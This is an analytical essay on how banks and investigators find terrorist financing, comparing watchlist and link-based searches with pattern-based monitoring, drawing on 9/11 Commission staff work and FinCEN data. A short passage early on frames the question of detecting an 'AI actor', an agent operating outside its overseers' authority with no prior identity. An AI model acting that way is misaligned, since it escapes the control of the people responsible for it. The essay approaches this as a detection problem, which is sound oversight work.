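# Finding terrorist financing with and without a watchlist, and what this means for detecting AI actors

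## Searching for a known person and searching for suspicious behaviour

Terrorist financing is the raising, moving and spending of money for terrorism. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a staff report of the 9/11 Commission, divides it into two activities. One is fund-raising, where a group collects donations, often through a charity, and diverts part of them. The other is paying for a cell's rent, food, travel, training and attack. Cells need little money: the report estimates that the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of that went through American bank accounts over nearly two years.

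When governments turned to terrorist financing, banks already had a system for reporting crime, but it was designed to detect money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits. A drug trafficker has a lot of cash and no good explanation for it, whereas a terrorist cell's money may come from a legal source, in sums that may be no larger than a student's. Since 2001, banks have been expected under international standards to look for both money laundering and terrorist financing.

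Bank records can lead an investigator to a terrorist in two ways. The investigator may already suspect somebody and search the records for that person, or a bank may notice odd behaviour by a customer nobody suspects. Both kinds of search run every day in the same banks, often on the same payment.

### One payment through a bank

In a hypothetical case, a customer of an American bank who gives his occupation as student receives a $9,000 wire transfer from abroad.

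The bank first compared his name with a watchlist of people and organisations when he opened the account, or during processing that night. The main public watchlist in the United States comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs economic sanctions. When the wire arrives, the bank checks the names of the parties against the list again before it carries out the transfer. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control* sets out what examiners expect of this name screening (the FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators agree on how to inspect banks). Software picks out exact matches and near spellings, and an employee then decides whether each hit is the listed party or someone with a similar name. If the match is valid, the bank must execute the payment order, hold the funds in a separate blocked account rather than return them, and tell OFAC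 within ten business days. Banks also recheck existing customers when the list changes, so a customer who passed an earlier check can match later without having done anything new.

Our student matches no one on the watchlist, so the $9,000 reaches his account. What he does with it is then subject to transaction monitoring, in which software and staff look for payments that are unusual for the customer or resemble known crimes. In a small bank, an employee may read a daily printout of, for example, cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, just under the level at which a bank must report cash automatically. A large bank runs software that applies many rules or compares each customer's transactions with his own history and with those of similar customers.

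Suppose the wire raises an alert because few of the bank's students receive that much from overseas. An analyst checks what the bank knows about the customer. A letter about tuition fees might settle the matter. If nothing explains the payment, the analyst passes the file to a colleague or committee with authority to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The threshold for filing is low. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must file on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money may involve crime, or if the payment makes no sense for this customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank does not have to identify the crime. It must file within 30 days, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, which may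 be some time after the software raised the alert. Nobody is allowed to tell the customer about the report. A bank that suspects a link to terrorism against the United States should also telephone the authorities immediately.

The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. In *Terrorism Financing Indicators for Financial Institutions in the United States*, Gordon (2012) describes the standard process, in which the FIU analyses the report together with other data and then recommends to law enforcement which customers or transactions to investigate. The volumes suggest that few reports are handled this way individually. In its review of fiscal year 2025, FinCEN counted 4.8 million SARs and about 540 analytical reports of its own. Police, regulators and security agencies ran more than 63.9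 million searches of the filings that year. Most SARs seem to sit in a database until someone's search finds them. The report on our student may sit unused for two years and then matter a great deal when an FBI agent searches for his name.

### Seeded and seedless detection

A seed is an item already tied to a suspect, such as a name, an account, a phone number, an address or a cryptocurrency wallet. Seeded detection means finding an account or a person by matching data against a seed, or by following links outward from one. Seedless detection means picking out a customer by behaviour or profile alone, with no prior information about that customer. Name screening is seeded and transaction monitoring is mostly seedless, though a bank may also start a seeded review of a customer because the police have asked about them.

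American law makes nearly the same distinction in the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000ee–3*). The Act defines "data mining" as a pattern-based search for signs of terrorist or criminal activity that is not "subject-based" and does not retrieve records using a particular person's identifiers, or other inputs associated with a particular person or group. Any federal agency that runs such a programme must report on it to Congress, including how well it works or is likely to work.

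The law requires published assessments of seedless programmes but not of seeded ones, which makes the two methods hard to compare. Nextgov's *Advocacy group urges a broader view of data mining* (2010) noted that the 2009 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence left out many counterterrorism projects built on link analysis, and so gave no account of their effectiveness. According to a National Academies Press volume, the Department of Homeland Security's privacy office similarly left Secure Flight, which matches airline passengers against a watchlist, out of its 2006 data-mining report because the matching starts from a known name. The evidence on seeded programmes therefore comes largely from case histories and from officials describing their own successes.

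### Names, links and past cases

"Prior information" can mean several different things. In the simplest case, the seed is the name of the person the investigator wants. In August 2001 the US government had reason to believe that Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were al Qaeda operatives inside the country. Both had bank accounts in their own names. The 9/11 Commission staff judged their transactions "utterly routine", so a bank could not have exposed them by studying those transactions. But the men were paying for hotel rooms by debit card. Starting from their names, the FBI could have used those payments to find them if it had known which banks to ask and got the records fast enough.

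Investigators can also use the same records to find a known person's associates through shared addresses, accounts, devices, phones or payments, which is called link analysis. On 27 August al Hazmi bought tickets on American Airlines Flight 77 for himself and his brother Salem. Hani Hanjour, who would pilot the hijacked plane, had opened a savings account at al Hazmi's bank at the same time as he did and had given the same address. Majed Moqed had done the same with al Hazmi at another small bank on 9 July. An investigator who started from al Hazmi could have reached the other three without finding their names on any list. Link analysis is still a seeded search, because it needs a known person such as al Hazmi to start from. The evidence against the people it finds is weaker than the evidence against that first person, because terrorists also share addresses with landlords and flatmates who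 know nothing about their plans.

Training labels are known past cases used to teach a statistical model. An analyst marks old accounts as "terrorist" or "not terrorist", and the model learns which features separate the two groups. Banks did something similar by hand long before they had such models. Gordon recounts that FIUs and the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards in this area, studied known laundering cases and published the recurring patterns as "typologies". Banks then built their monitoring from these typologies.

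A system trained this way uses a good deal of knowledge about terrorists in general but none about the next customer, so the objection that it is hardly seedless is only partly fair. A practical test is to delete from the search every item tied to a particular person or group and see whether the customer still comes up. A rule that flags students who receive large wires from abroad would still work without those items, but a rule that flags anyone who sends money to one particular facilitator's account would not, so the second rule is seeded even if it looks like ordinary monitoring.

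Labels also depend on a supply of past cases, and terrorism offers few. Gordon began with 266 American prosecutions related to terrorism. Thirty involved financial institutions, and only 24 of those had enough public detail about the transactions to examine for patterns. Fraud investigators are far better off, because defrauded customers complain and each complaint supplies a confirmed case. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a matching conclusion: data mining has helped companies spot consumer fraud and is less helpful against terrorism, because so little is known about which patterns indicate it. (The FBI and a group of large New York banks had by then tried to draw up a financial profile of a terrorist, without success.)

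### What counts as a proactive hit

A proactive hit is a discovery made from financial data before an attack or an arrest. Tracing money afterwards shows only that the records existed, even when the detective work is excellent. According to *Counterterrorist Financing Still a Work in Progress 20 Years After 9/11*, from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, none of the institutions that handled the hijackers' money filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) until officials had made the names public, so any reports they filed were retrospective.

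A find can be proactive whether or not it is seeded. If the FBI had located al Mihdhar through his debit card in August 2001, the find would have been both proactive and seeded. A proactive find without a seed is harder to show, because the bank's suspicion has to come first and rest on the customer's behaviour, and somebody has to act on it in time.

Official statistics seldom show whether a bank's report or the investigators' suspicion came first. An unusually clear example from outside terrorism comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one bank filing tied to the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations originated from a filing. Advocates and critics of bank reporting could each quote an accurate figure to support their view.

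Sensible confidentiality practices can make a SAR that law enforcement prompted look, years later, exactly like one the bank filed on its own initiative. A grand jury subpoena for a customer's records should prompt the bank to review his account, and the review may lead to a SAR, but law enforcement discourages banks from mentioning the subpoena in it. If the bank received a national security letter instead, which is a secret demand for records in counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases, FFIEC tells it not to mention the letter at all.

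### The arithmetic of a rare target

Seedless detection is so much harder partly because terrorists are rare. Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose a country has 50 million account holders and 500 of them are terrorists. The base rate, the share of the searched population that the search is meant to find, is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a test flags 99% of terrorists and clears 99% of everyone else. When run on every account, the test flags 495 terrorists and 1% of the 49,999,500 innocent customers, which is 499,995 people, so about one flag in a thousand is correct.

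That last figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really are what the search is looking for. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of terrorists the test flags and *f* for the share of innocent people it flags:

PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is 0.00001, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, so the PPV is 0.00099. Raising *s* to 1 would barely change the PPV. It depends almost entirely on *f*, because *f* applies to nearly 50 million people.

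Arguments of this kind became popular among critics of mass surveillance. Schneier's 2006 blog post *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* reprinted a version by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin assumed a test that wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. He calculated that even then just 1.3% of the people flagged would be terrorists, and concluded that such surveillance is useless for finding them.

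Several of Schneier's readers thought this went too far, and they had a point. If a flag only sends a file to an analyst, rather than leading straight to an arrest, then a pool in which one person in a hundred is a terrorist would be very useful to investigators. Even in a pool with one in a thousand, the share of terrorists is a hundred times higher than in the general population. One reader sketched a system in which staff narrow the pool in stages, collecting more data at each. Another observed that nobody can call a hit rate good or bad without deciding how much harm comes from missing terrorists and from wrongly suspecting people.

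So the arithmetic does not rule out seedless detection. In the example, reviewing each flag for an hour would take about half a million hours, or 250 person-years, which a rich country could afford to find 495 terrorists. But the review is useful only if it can establish whether the flagged person is a terrorist. An analyst learns little by rereading the payments that set off the flag, and getting new evidence from a wiretap or an informant takes far more than an hour and would intrude on 499,995 innocent people. The example also assumes 99% accuracy, which a real test would have to achieve using only a handful of past cases.

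### What a seed adds

The same arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. To update the odds that a person is a terrorist, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if he is a terrorist than if he is not. This rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. A random account holder starts at odds of 1 to 99,999. The imaginary test is 99 times more likely to flag a terrorist than anyone else, so a flag moves him to 99 to 99,999, or about 1 in 1,000, as before.

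Suppose an investigator wants a 1 in 10 chance that someone is a terrorist before opening a full inquiry. Moving from odds of 1 to 99,999 to odds of 1 to 9 requires evidence that is about 11,000 times more likely for a terrorist than for anyone else. Two 99% tests would nearly provide that, since 99 times 99 is 9,801, but only if their errors were independent. Tests based on the same bank statements will tend to be wrong about the same people.

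A good intelligence lead can supply the whole factor of 11,000 before anyone looks at a payment. If an agency has a list of 100 names and only 10 are right, it has named 10 of the 500 terrorists, or 2%, and 90 of the 49,999,500 innocent people, or about 0.00018%. The first share is about 11,000 times the second. The list is therefore far stronger evidence than the 99% test, even though 90% of its names are wrong.

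A watchlist also makes the payments worth reading. If a man on the list already has a 1 in 10 chance of being involved, a flag from the 99% test raises that chance to about 92%, provided the test's errors are unrelated to how he came to be listed. For a random customer, the same flag raises the chance to only 1 in 1,000.

The drawback is that the list misses 490 of the 500 terrorists. Of the rest, link analysis will find only those who shared an address, a phone or a payment with someone on the list. Investigators also have to match each seed to the right account, which they may fail to do if the suspect has a common name or banks under a false one.

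### The claim, and the question about AI

The claim under examination is that most of the early finds of terrorists in financial data were seeded, meaning that someone outside the bank supplied a name or a link, which was then traced through the records. The 9/11 Commission staff gave an early version of the reasoning when they wrote that the government may have intelligence that could identify terrorists and that banks generally do not. A speaker named Small said on a panel reported by Thomson Reuters, "Banks aren't going to be able to find terrorists by looking at financial transactions." He thought they could do so only with information from law enforcement or intelligence agencies. His view applies to what has happened as well as to what is possible, so cases in which a bank's own suspicion came first would count against it.

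Such information may not exist for an AI actor, here meaning an AI agent acting outside the authority of the people responsible for it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making payments, with little or no human approval of each step. An AI actor might have no earlier identity, known associates or intelligence file. What could an investigator match it against, and what might a bank, or any other company whose services it used, notice about its behaviour?

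## The attempt to profile terrorist bank customers after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators had detailed bank records for an entire terrorist cell. If the hijackers had used their accounts in a distinctive pattern, banks could look for other customers who did the same, even without a name to start from. The FBI, FinCEN and a group of New York banks each tried to find such a pattern.

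### The FBI's profile

Dennis Lormel, head of the FBI's Financial Crimes Section, gave Congress a profile of the hijackers' accounts in February 2002. Banks could read it that August in the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group's *The SAR Activity Review* (2002), a bulletin that regulators, police and the banking industry produce together.

The 19 hijackers had opened 24 accounts at four American banks, usually within 30 days of entering the country and with $3,000 to $5,000 in cash or the equivalent. They tended to open accounts in groups of three or four. They often gave the same addresses and phone numbers, and many of the addresses were mailboxes. Some accounts received wires from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Germany. The men withdrew money as soon as it arrived, mostly by debit card, and checked their balances often. The FBI found no pattern in the timing of their deposits and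 payments. The 9/11 Commission staff added that the men gave their occupation as student and spent a large share of their income on flight schools and airfare, particularly first-class airfare.

Most of the profile would fit a foreign student in his first term, who has a debit card, flatmates and money from home. The flight schools and first-class tickets were more unusual, but they were specific to the 9/11 plot. The staff thought the profile might catch another plot exactly like it, but expected the next one to look entirely different.

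The profile was based on the hijackers' accounts but did not fit all of them. Lormel told Congress that the hijackers opened no savings accounts and used branches of large, well-known banks. The Commission staff later described savings accounts that Nawaf al Hazmi and Hani Hanjour had opened at a small bank in New Jersey, so a bank that applied Lormel's list literally would have missed those accounts.

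One bank's ordinary checks did flag a hijacker before the attacks, but as a possible fraudster. A branch refused to cash a cheque for Marwan al Shehhi, one of the plot's leaders, because his identity documents showed different addresses, and the bank then issued a routine internal alert to watch his account for fraud. The 9/11 Commission's staff saw no reason in the incident to suspect serious crime, and judged that even with hindsight no bank should have filed a SAR on any of the hijackers.

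### FinCEN's patterns and the Clearing House

FinCEN started from reports that banks had already filed. Its *Aspects of Financial Transactions Indicative of Terrorist Funding*, published in January 2002, describes five cases, each with a list of warning signs. In one case, two employees of a grocery market and a third person deposited money in amounts just below the threshold at which a bank must report cash. They immediately wrote cheques to a fourth person, and the cheques cleared through banks in a Middle Eastern country. All three had given the bank the same address. The warning signs listed for this case included splitting deposits to stay under the reporting threshold, using different tellers on the same day, and the involvement of several "nationals of countries associated with terrorist activity".

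That last sign appears in all five cases, though the wording varies. FinCEN warned banks not to treat nationality alone as an indication of terrorism, but said it could add to suspicion alongside other signs. But as the 9/11 Commission staff pointed out, the other signs were mostly familiar signs of money laundering. Apart from the customers' nationality, little in the cases pointed to terrorism.

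The cases were also poor training labels, because FinCEN wrote only that the transactions "could be associated with" terrorist financing and did not claim that anyone involved had financed terrorism. A bank that learned from these examples might find more customers who split their deposits and sent money to the Middle East, without knowing whether the original customers had financed terrorism. By August, the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group was telling banks that terrorist fund-raising was hard to separate from ordinary financial crime, and that transactions alone might not identify it.

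The New York Clearing House, a consortium of the largest banks, made the most sustained attempt. It worked with government investigators for two years to develop a profile of terrorist operatives and concluded that it could not be done. This is the best evidence against profiling from the period, since the banks had customer records to test a profile on and good reason to want one. But the Commission staff describe only the outcome, not the data or the methods. The group may have tested statistical models, or it may have only compared a handful of case files, which would make its failure much weaker evidence against profiling.

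### What banks reported in the meantime

Banks reported customers before they had a reliable profile. Between April 1996 and the attacks, they filed only 21 SARs describing terrorism-related activity, according to the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group. The reasons they gave all involved someone on OFAC's list or someone they already believed had terrorist links. The number of these reports rose steeply after the attacks and then fell. The table combines the August 2002 count with a later FinCEN count and a third from the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group's *The SAR Activity Review* (2003).

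| Period | SARs mentioning terrorism | Prompted by names or subpoenas | From the bank's own review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2001 to March 2002 | about 1,600 | 1,369 | at most 94 |
| April to September 2002 | 717 | 531 | 153 |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 290 | 84 | 206 |

(The rows do not all add up, because some reports gave no reason or fell outside both groups.)

Banks' own reviews produced 71% of the 290 reports in the last row, mainly because name matches fell from 1,369 to 84. The Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group took this row as a sign that banks were learning to spot possible terrorist activity without government lists. Reports from banks' own reviews did at least double, which gives that view some support, but three banks filed more than half of the 290 reports.

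Not all 206 reports were seedless, either. The banks' criteria included media reports about suspected terrorists, which can supply a seed as easily as an official list can. Another criterion was the occupation "student", chiefly at flight schools, as in the FBI's profile. In the first months after the attacks, banks had filed 40 reports because the customer was a pilot or was learning to fly. The group did not publish how many people in these reports turned out to be terrorists, so the rise in banks' own reports does not show that banks found more terrorists.

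### Who holds the information

The fullest explanation of why the profiles failed comes from Roth, Greenburg and Wille, in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, the 2004 study that contains the Commission staff's chapter on banks. (The commissioners themselves did not approve the text, so the views are the staff's.)

Their argument starts with money laundering. A bank is well placed to notice a trafficker's unexplained cash because it knows what its customer does for a living. A large cash deposit is ordinary from Wal-Mart but unusual from someone whose only reported income is a Social Security cheque. The bank can also ignore many small transactions, because laundering involves large ones. So it made sense for the law to have banks watch their customers and report to the government.

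The bank loses these advantages when a terrorist cell makes small, ordinary payments. An analyst can carefully compare the account with the customer's stated occupation and find no mismatch. Khalid al Mihdhar differed from other customers because of his connection to al Qaeda, which the government had learned about through intelligence but his bank had no way of knowing about. The 9/11 Commission staff concluded that banks could help most by keeping accurate records of who their customers were and producing those records quickly when the government asked about a suspect.

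William Fox, then FinCEN's director, accepted much of this diagnosis. In a September 2004 speech, *The Financial War on Terror and Organized Crime* (Fox, 2004), he compared money-laundering investigators to people watching large amounts of dirty cash through a telescope. He said terrorist financing needed a microscope because the amounts were often so small.

The staff's argument is a good reason to think that banks lack the crucial information, but it does not show that anyone else has it. The staff wrote that the government "may" have intelligence that identifies terrorists. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they wrote that most of this intelligence was too imprecise to act on and that it often came from dubious sources.

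Richard Clarke, a former National Security Council official, had proposed to the Senate that bank compliance staff be given security clearances so that they would know what to look for. The Commission staff opposed this. They argued that intelligence reports rarely named account holders, and that banks might close innocent people's accounts because of unproven allegations. An official at one large financial institution had told them that New York City alone had 85 Mohamed Attas. If an agency had a useful name, it could usually share the name without revealing the secrets behind it. Fox wanted to go further and share sensitive information with banks systematically, rather than only when a lead pointed to a particular institution. But he and the staff agreed that banks needed information from the government.

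The argument also relies heavily on one cell, whose members received money from abroad and banked under their own names. A cell that funded itself through fraud would give a bank more to notice. Even then, the bank might well treat the customer as a fraudster, as al Shehhi's bank did.

### Why charities are no easier

Fund-raising involves much larger sums, which might make it easier to spot. The Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that the US government designated a terrorist supporter in 2002, sent $3.2 million overseas in 1999 and $3.7 million in 2000. Another Illinois charity designated that year, the Benevolence International Foundation, received more than $15 million in donations between 1995 and 2000.

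A bank could see all of those transfers and still not know what they were for. A charity that collects small donations and wires the total to Chechnya or Afghanistan every month may be feeding people in a war zone, funding fighters, or both. The transfer goes to the charity's own foreign office or to an affiliate, and any diversion probably happens after that, overseas, where the American bank can't see it. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, the government would need something like a wiretap or an informant to tell a charity that funds terrorists from one that doesn't. Even that might not be enough, since two years after Benevolence International was designated, the staff considered it an open question whether the charity had funded al Qaeda at all.

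A bank with no other indicators may fall back on customers' religion or ethnicity. The staff rejected this as unfair and useless, since the vast majority of Muslim and Arab customers have nothing to do with terrorism. They accepted that religion or ethnicity could be one factor among many in judging a particular account.

The staff still thought banks should keep looking for signs of terrorist financing, because this makes open fund-raising harder. Before the attacks, some donors to one suspect charity had written pro-jihad comments on their cheques. People who expect a bank to read their cheques will presumably stop doing that, and will have to move money in ways that cost more and carry more risk. The staff called this deterrent effect significant but admitted that nobody could measure it. Their argument is reasonable, and it means that a lack of proactive hits does not prove monitoring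 worthless. But defenders of monitoring could make the same argument however badly it performed, so deterrence alone is a weak argument for it.

### Two men whom the government already knew

The staff worked through the search the FBI might have made for al Mihdhar and al Hazmi in August 2001 to show how investigators can use bank records once they have a name.

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, retrace how the government came to have the names of al Hazmi and al Mihdhar. (Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.) In January 2000, covert surveillance revealed a meeting of terrorists in Kuala Lumpur that both men attended. The CIA learned in March that al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but did not notify the FBI. On 21 August 2001, an FBI analyst working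 with the CIA understood the significance of the men's visits to the United States. Three days later, 18 days before the attacks, officials put both on a State Department watchlist. The FBI gave a single agent, who had never had a counterterrorism lead before, 30 days to open a case and make some effort to find al Mihdhar.

Had the FBI found either man through his debit card, it could have found the other, because they often went to the bank together. The shared addresses and the ticket purchase described earlier would then have led to the other three hijackers of Flight 77. Jonas and Harper also list connections to hijackers on other flights. Ahmed al Nami applied for a Florida identity card with an address that al Hazmi had also used. Abdulaziz al Omari booked his ticket with Mohamed Atta's frequent flyer number and credit card, and gave a phone number that two other hijackers also used.

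Profiling can be compared unusually directly with a search that starts from a known suspect, because both use the same bank records. Both methods also use shared addresses. In the FBI's profile, a shared address mostly picks out flatmates. But if one of the flatmates is a suspected al Qaeda operative, the shared address is a good reason to find out who the others are.

The search would have worked only if several things had gone right, though, most of which the 9/11 Commission staff acknowledged. An agent would have had to think of using bank records, which few did at the time. He would then have had to pick the right banks out of thousands. He would probably have begun with large banks where he knew somebody, but the accounts were at small banks in New Jersey. (Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act has since let investigators send a name to thousands of banks at once.) The banks would have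 had to answer within days, but they usually searched their files after receiving a subpoena and sent paper copies. The two men also had to be using their real names.

Even a successful search would have identified only five men who knew each other, two of them suspected of belonging to al Qaeda. The FBI would still have needed grounds to hold them or time to watch them. The staff wrote that no one can say where the investigation would have led.

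The staff also asked whether the FBI could do better after the attacks. The founder of its new Terrorist Financing Operations Section told them that it would now find al Mihdhar "in a heartbeat", but that the old system had had an extremely low chance of finding him in time. The staff describe only one search for suspected terrorists inside the United States. The section started with the names of suspected infiltrators and tracked them very quickly through their transactions, but they turned out not to be terrorists. The staff also report that financial tracking prevented attacks in a foreign country on several occasions, but give too little detail for an outsider to check this.

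Jonas and Harper doubt that the FBI needed bank records to get started. They argue that a private investigator could have searched commercial databases of public records and found al Hazmi's driving licence, his car registration and his entry in the San Diego telephone directory. He was banking in New Jersey by that summer, so the directory might have given only an old address. Even so, their argument makes the government's knowledge of his name look more important and the bank's records somewhat less important.

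### The case for following links

From this history, Jonas and Harper draw the general rule that investigators should start from suspects and follow links outward. They call this subject-based analysis, which is close to seeded detection, and contrast it with "predictive data mining", which searches for statistical patterns.

Their main objection to data mining is that there are too few past cases to learn from. Major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently from the last. A model trained on the hijackers would learn to treat flight training as a warning sign, but the next group might not need any.

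Another approach is to flag anyone whose behaviour is unusual, without relying on past cases. Jonas and Harper object that everyone is unusual in some respect, and that terrorists could defeat such a search by acting as normally as possible. The hijackers' banking supports this second point, since it was already ordinary, with no sign that they were trying to fool a computer.

They also raise the familiar base-rate objection, using advertising as a comparison. Even after heavy spending on data mining, more than nine in ten of the people whom marketers pick out do not buy anything. That error rate hardly matters when each mistake wastes a dollar and a moment of somebody's time, but it matters a great deal when each mistake leads to an investigation.

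The argument that examples are scarce is strong, but it is based only on attacks. A bank might also learn from the records of fund-raisers, convicted supporters and people involved in foiled plots. There are still few such people, as Gordon found, but a model might learn something from a small set, and the economist Steven Levitt later tried this approach.

Intelligence can also supply a pattern before there are any past cases. Jonas and Harper imagine an informant who says that a certain man visited Afghanistan in 2001. Business records show that he later trained as a scuba diver, and files on a captured computer show that al Qaeda plans to use divers against cruise ships. They offer this as an example of starting from a suspect. Without the informant, investigators could still search the records of diving schools, which would be a far smaller job than searching the whole population. This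 search would fall somewhere between the two methods, since it starts from a known plan but no known person.

### Hindsight on both sides

For their own test of data mining, Jonas and Harper use the work of Hank Asher, who owned the information company Seisint. In the days after the attacks, Asher searched his data for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, five of whom were hijackers.

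Jonas and Harper dismiss the result because more than 99% of the list was wrong. This seems to me the weaker of their two objections. Five of the 1,200 people on the list were hijackers, or one in 240, compared with about one in 16 million of the US population. If Asher had produced that list in August 2001, it would have been an extraordinary lead, and the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. Their better objection is that he made the list after the attack, when he could choose his criteria knowing who the attackers were and what they had done. To test the method, he would have had to apply it to a plot that nobody yet knew about.

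The same objection applies to the links between the hijackers. Anyone who already has all 19 names can pick out every address and phone number the men shared from their records. In August 2001 those links were mixed in with the men's links to landlords, neighbours and fellow students, and Jonas and Harper do not say how many of these other links there were.

A made-up example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose al Hazmi had links of this sort to 50 people. Three of them were Salem al Hazmi, Hanjour and Majed Moqed, so 6% of this first list would be hijackers, which is very good. Now suppose each of the 50 had links to another 50. The second list would have 2,500 names, and even if it included all 17 hijackers who were not on the watchlist, they would make up only 0.7% of it. That is not much better than Asher's list. An investigator could improve the second list by putting people with several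 links at the top, but would still have 2,500 names to sort through.

Jonas and Harper partly concede the point. They say that suggesting a proper investigation would have caught all 19 hijackers is "Monday morning quarterbacking", and claim only that detaining the right few might have derailed the plot. This claim holds up fairly well because its starting point did not depend on hindsight: officials had put al Hazmi and al Mihdhar on a watchlist before the attacks, whereas Asher chose his criteria afterwards.

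Attackers can also adapt to link analysis. A group that has read about the hijackers can use separate addresses, separate cards and members with no record. Jonas and Harper raise this kind of objection to data mining but not to their own method, which an investigator can't use until at least one member of a cell is a suspect.

The 9/11 Commission staff called it "currently a near impossibility" to pick out unknown operatives by their transactions, but wanted research to continue in case somebody found a way that also protected privacy. Jonas and Harper disagreed about continuing, because they thought the work would waste money and take investigators away from real leads.

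## Searching American banks for named suspects

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main counterterrorism law Congress passed after the 2001 attacks, lets investigators send one request to thousands of banks. They therefore don't have to guess which bank a suspect uses, as they would have had to with Khalid al Mihdhar. Section 314(b) lets banks tell one another about customers they suspect.

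### From an investigator's request to a bank's reply

If an FBI agent suspects a man of financing a terrorist group but doesn't know where he banks, her agency can request a search. It must first certify that the investigation rests on credible evidence of terrorist financing or money laundering. In a money-laundering case, it must also certify that the matter is significant and that traditional methods have failed to find the information, according to FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*, a paper justifying the programme's renewal in 2025. State and local police, some European agencies and FinCEN itself can also make requests.

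FinCEN posts a new batch of names on a secure website every two weeks, and if it approves the request, it includes the man in the next one. FinCEN (2025) describes the rest of the procedure in a fact sheet. Each entry gives the suspect's name, his addresses and any other identifying details the agency can supply. Banks must search for any account he has held in the past 12 months, and for any transaction in the past six months that did not go through an account, such as a money transfer he paid for in cash. They have two weeks to report a match, and a bank that finds nothing does not reply. In an emergency the Treasury can ask for faster answers, and the 9/11 Commission staff wrote that it had sometimes asked for them within two days.

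The agent learns from a match only that the man is, or recently was, a customer. She still needs a subpoena or other legal authority to get his records. Once she has it, a bank with good systems can tell her almost immediately that he has booked a flight or rented a truck, though in 2004 many banks could not do this.

The FBI also has a quicker route for emergencies. Since the attacks it has kept a list of senior contacts at banks, brokerages, card companies and money-transfer firms, whom it can reach with a subpoena at night or on holidays. This works well if the FBI already knows which company to ask, while Section 314(a) is for cases where it doesn't.

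A 314(a) list resembles a watchlist, but banks are supposed to check their customers against it only once. FFIEC explains that nobody updates the list if investigators drop a case or a suspect turns out to be innocent. The people on it may not have been charged with anything, so FinCEN strongly discourages banks from refusing or closing an account solely because a customer's name is on the list.

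The names are also supposed to stay secret, which is difficult when thousands of institutions receive them. The media reported on two early requests, one in a Las Vegas criminal investigation and the other in a New York terrorism case, where the *New York Post* called the suspects to ask why the FBI was interested in them. The FBI responded by weighing the risk of a leak before each request. The Federal Reserve tells its bank examiners that an American bank may not pass the names to its own foreign branches unless the request allows it.

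### How many names, and how many matches

FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests by 2 September 2025, of which 886 concerned terrorism. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) gives the newest terrorism count, 940 of 9,091 requests by 23 June 2026. A later update in the same journal put the total at 9,403 by 15 September.

Congress created this power in response to a terrorist attack, but investigators now use it mostly for money-laundering cases. Terrorism's share fell from about 11% of requests up to September 2025 to under 6% (54 of 966) of those FinCEN added over roughly the next ten months.

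FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) has the best figures on matches. That year's 1,065 requests named 6,883 people and organisations. The 13,887 participating institutions returned 64,259 positive responses, an average of just over nine per subject. If every institution searched for every name, they carried out about 96 million searches, and roughly one in 1,500 produced a match.

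The average of nine matches per subject may not be typical, because a few suspects with dozens of accounts, or with very common names, might account for many of the matches. FinCEN does not publish how many subjects had no matches at any bank, how many matches turned out to be the wrong person, or separate match figures for the 58 terrorism requests.

The 9/11 Commission staff reported one early case in which investigators working on terrorism had found two bank accounts by conventional methods, and a 314(a) request then turned up 19 more across the country. An agent told the staff that investigators would never have found those 19 accounts otherwise. As in this case, the search can give the government a much fuller picture of somebody it already suspects. But the staff did not report what was in the accounts or whether anyone involved proved to be a terrorist.

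The time banks spend on the programme is also uncertain, because FinCEN's figures are inconsistent. In its paper on renewing the programme, FinCEN estimated that each institution spends about 39 hours a year on searches and reports, assuming 116 requests a year, five subjects per request and four minutes per subject. At the same four minutes each, the 6,883 subjects in the annual review would take about 460 hours. The running totals also support a number of requests higher than 116 a year, since they rose by 966 in less than ten months.

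The four-minute estimate is also disputed. FinCEN used 32 minutes in 2022, but went back to four because most searches are automated and end in either no match or an obvious one. One commenter on the 2025 renewal said that a credit union's staff may need one or two days to review a request. Some of the difference must come from old computer systems. In 2004, a regional bank had to email 28 people to answer a single request. But unclear matches also take time, and even good software produces many of them.

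### When is one name the same as another?

The simplest search looks for an identical name, which can easily miss people. Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels, and dialects and spelling conventions differ, so the same name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. Mohamed, Mohammed and Muhammad are all common spellings of one name, and a man may have different ones on his passport and his bank card.

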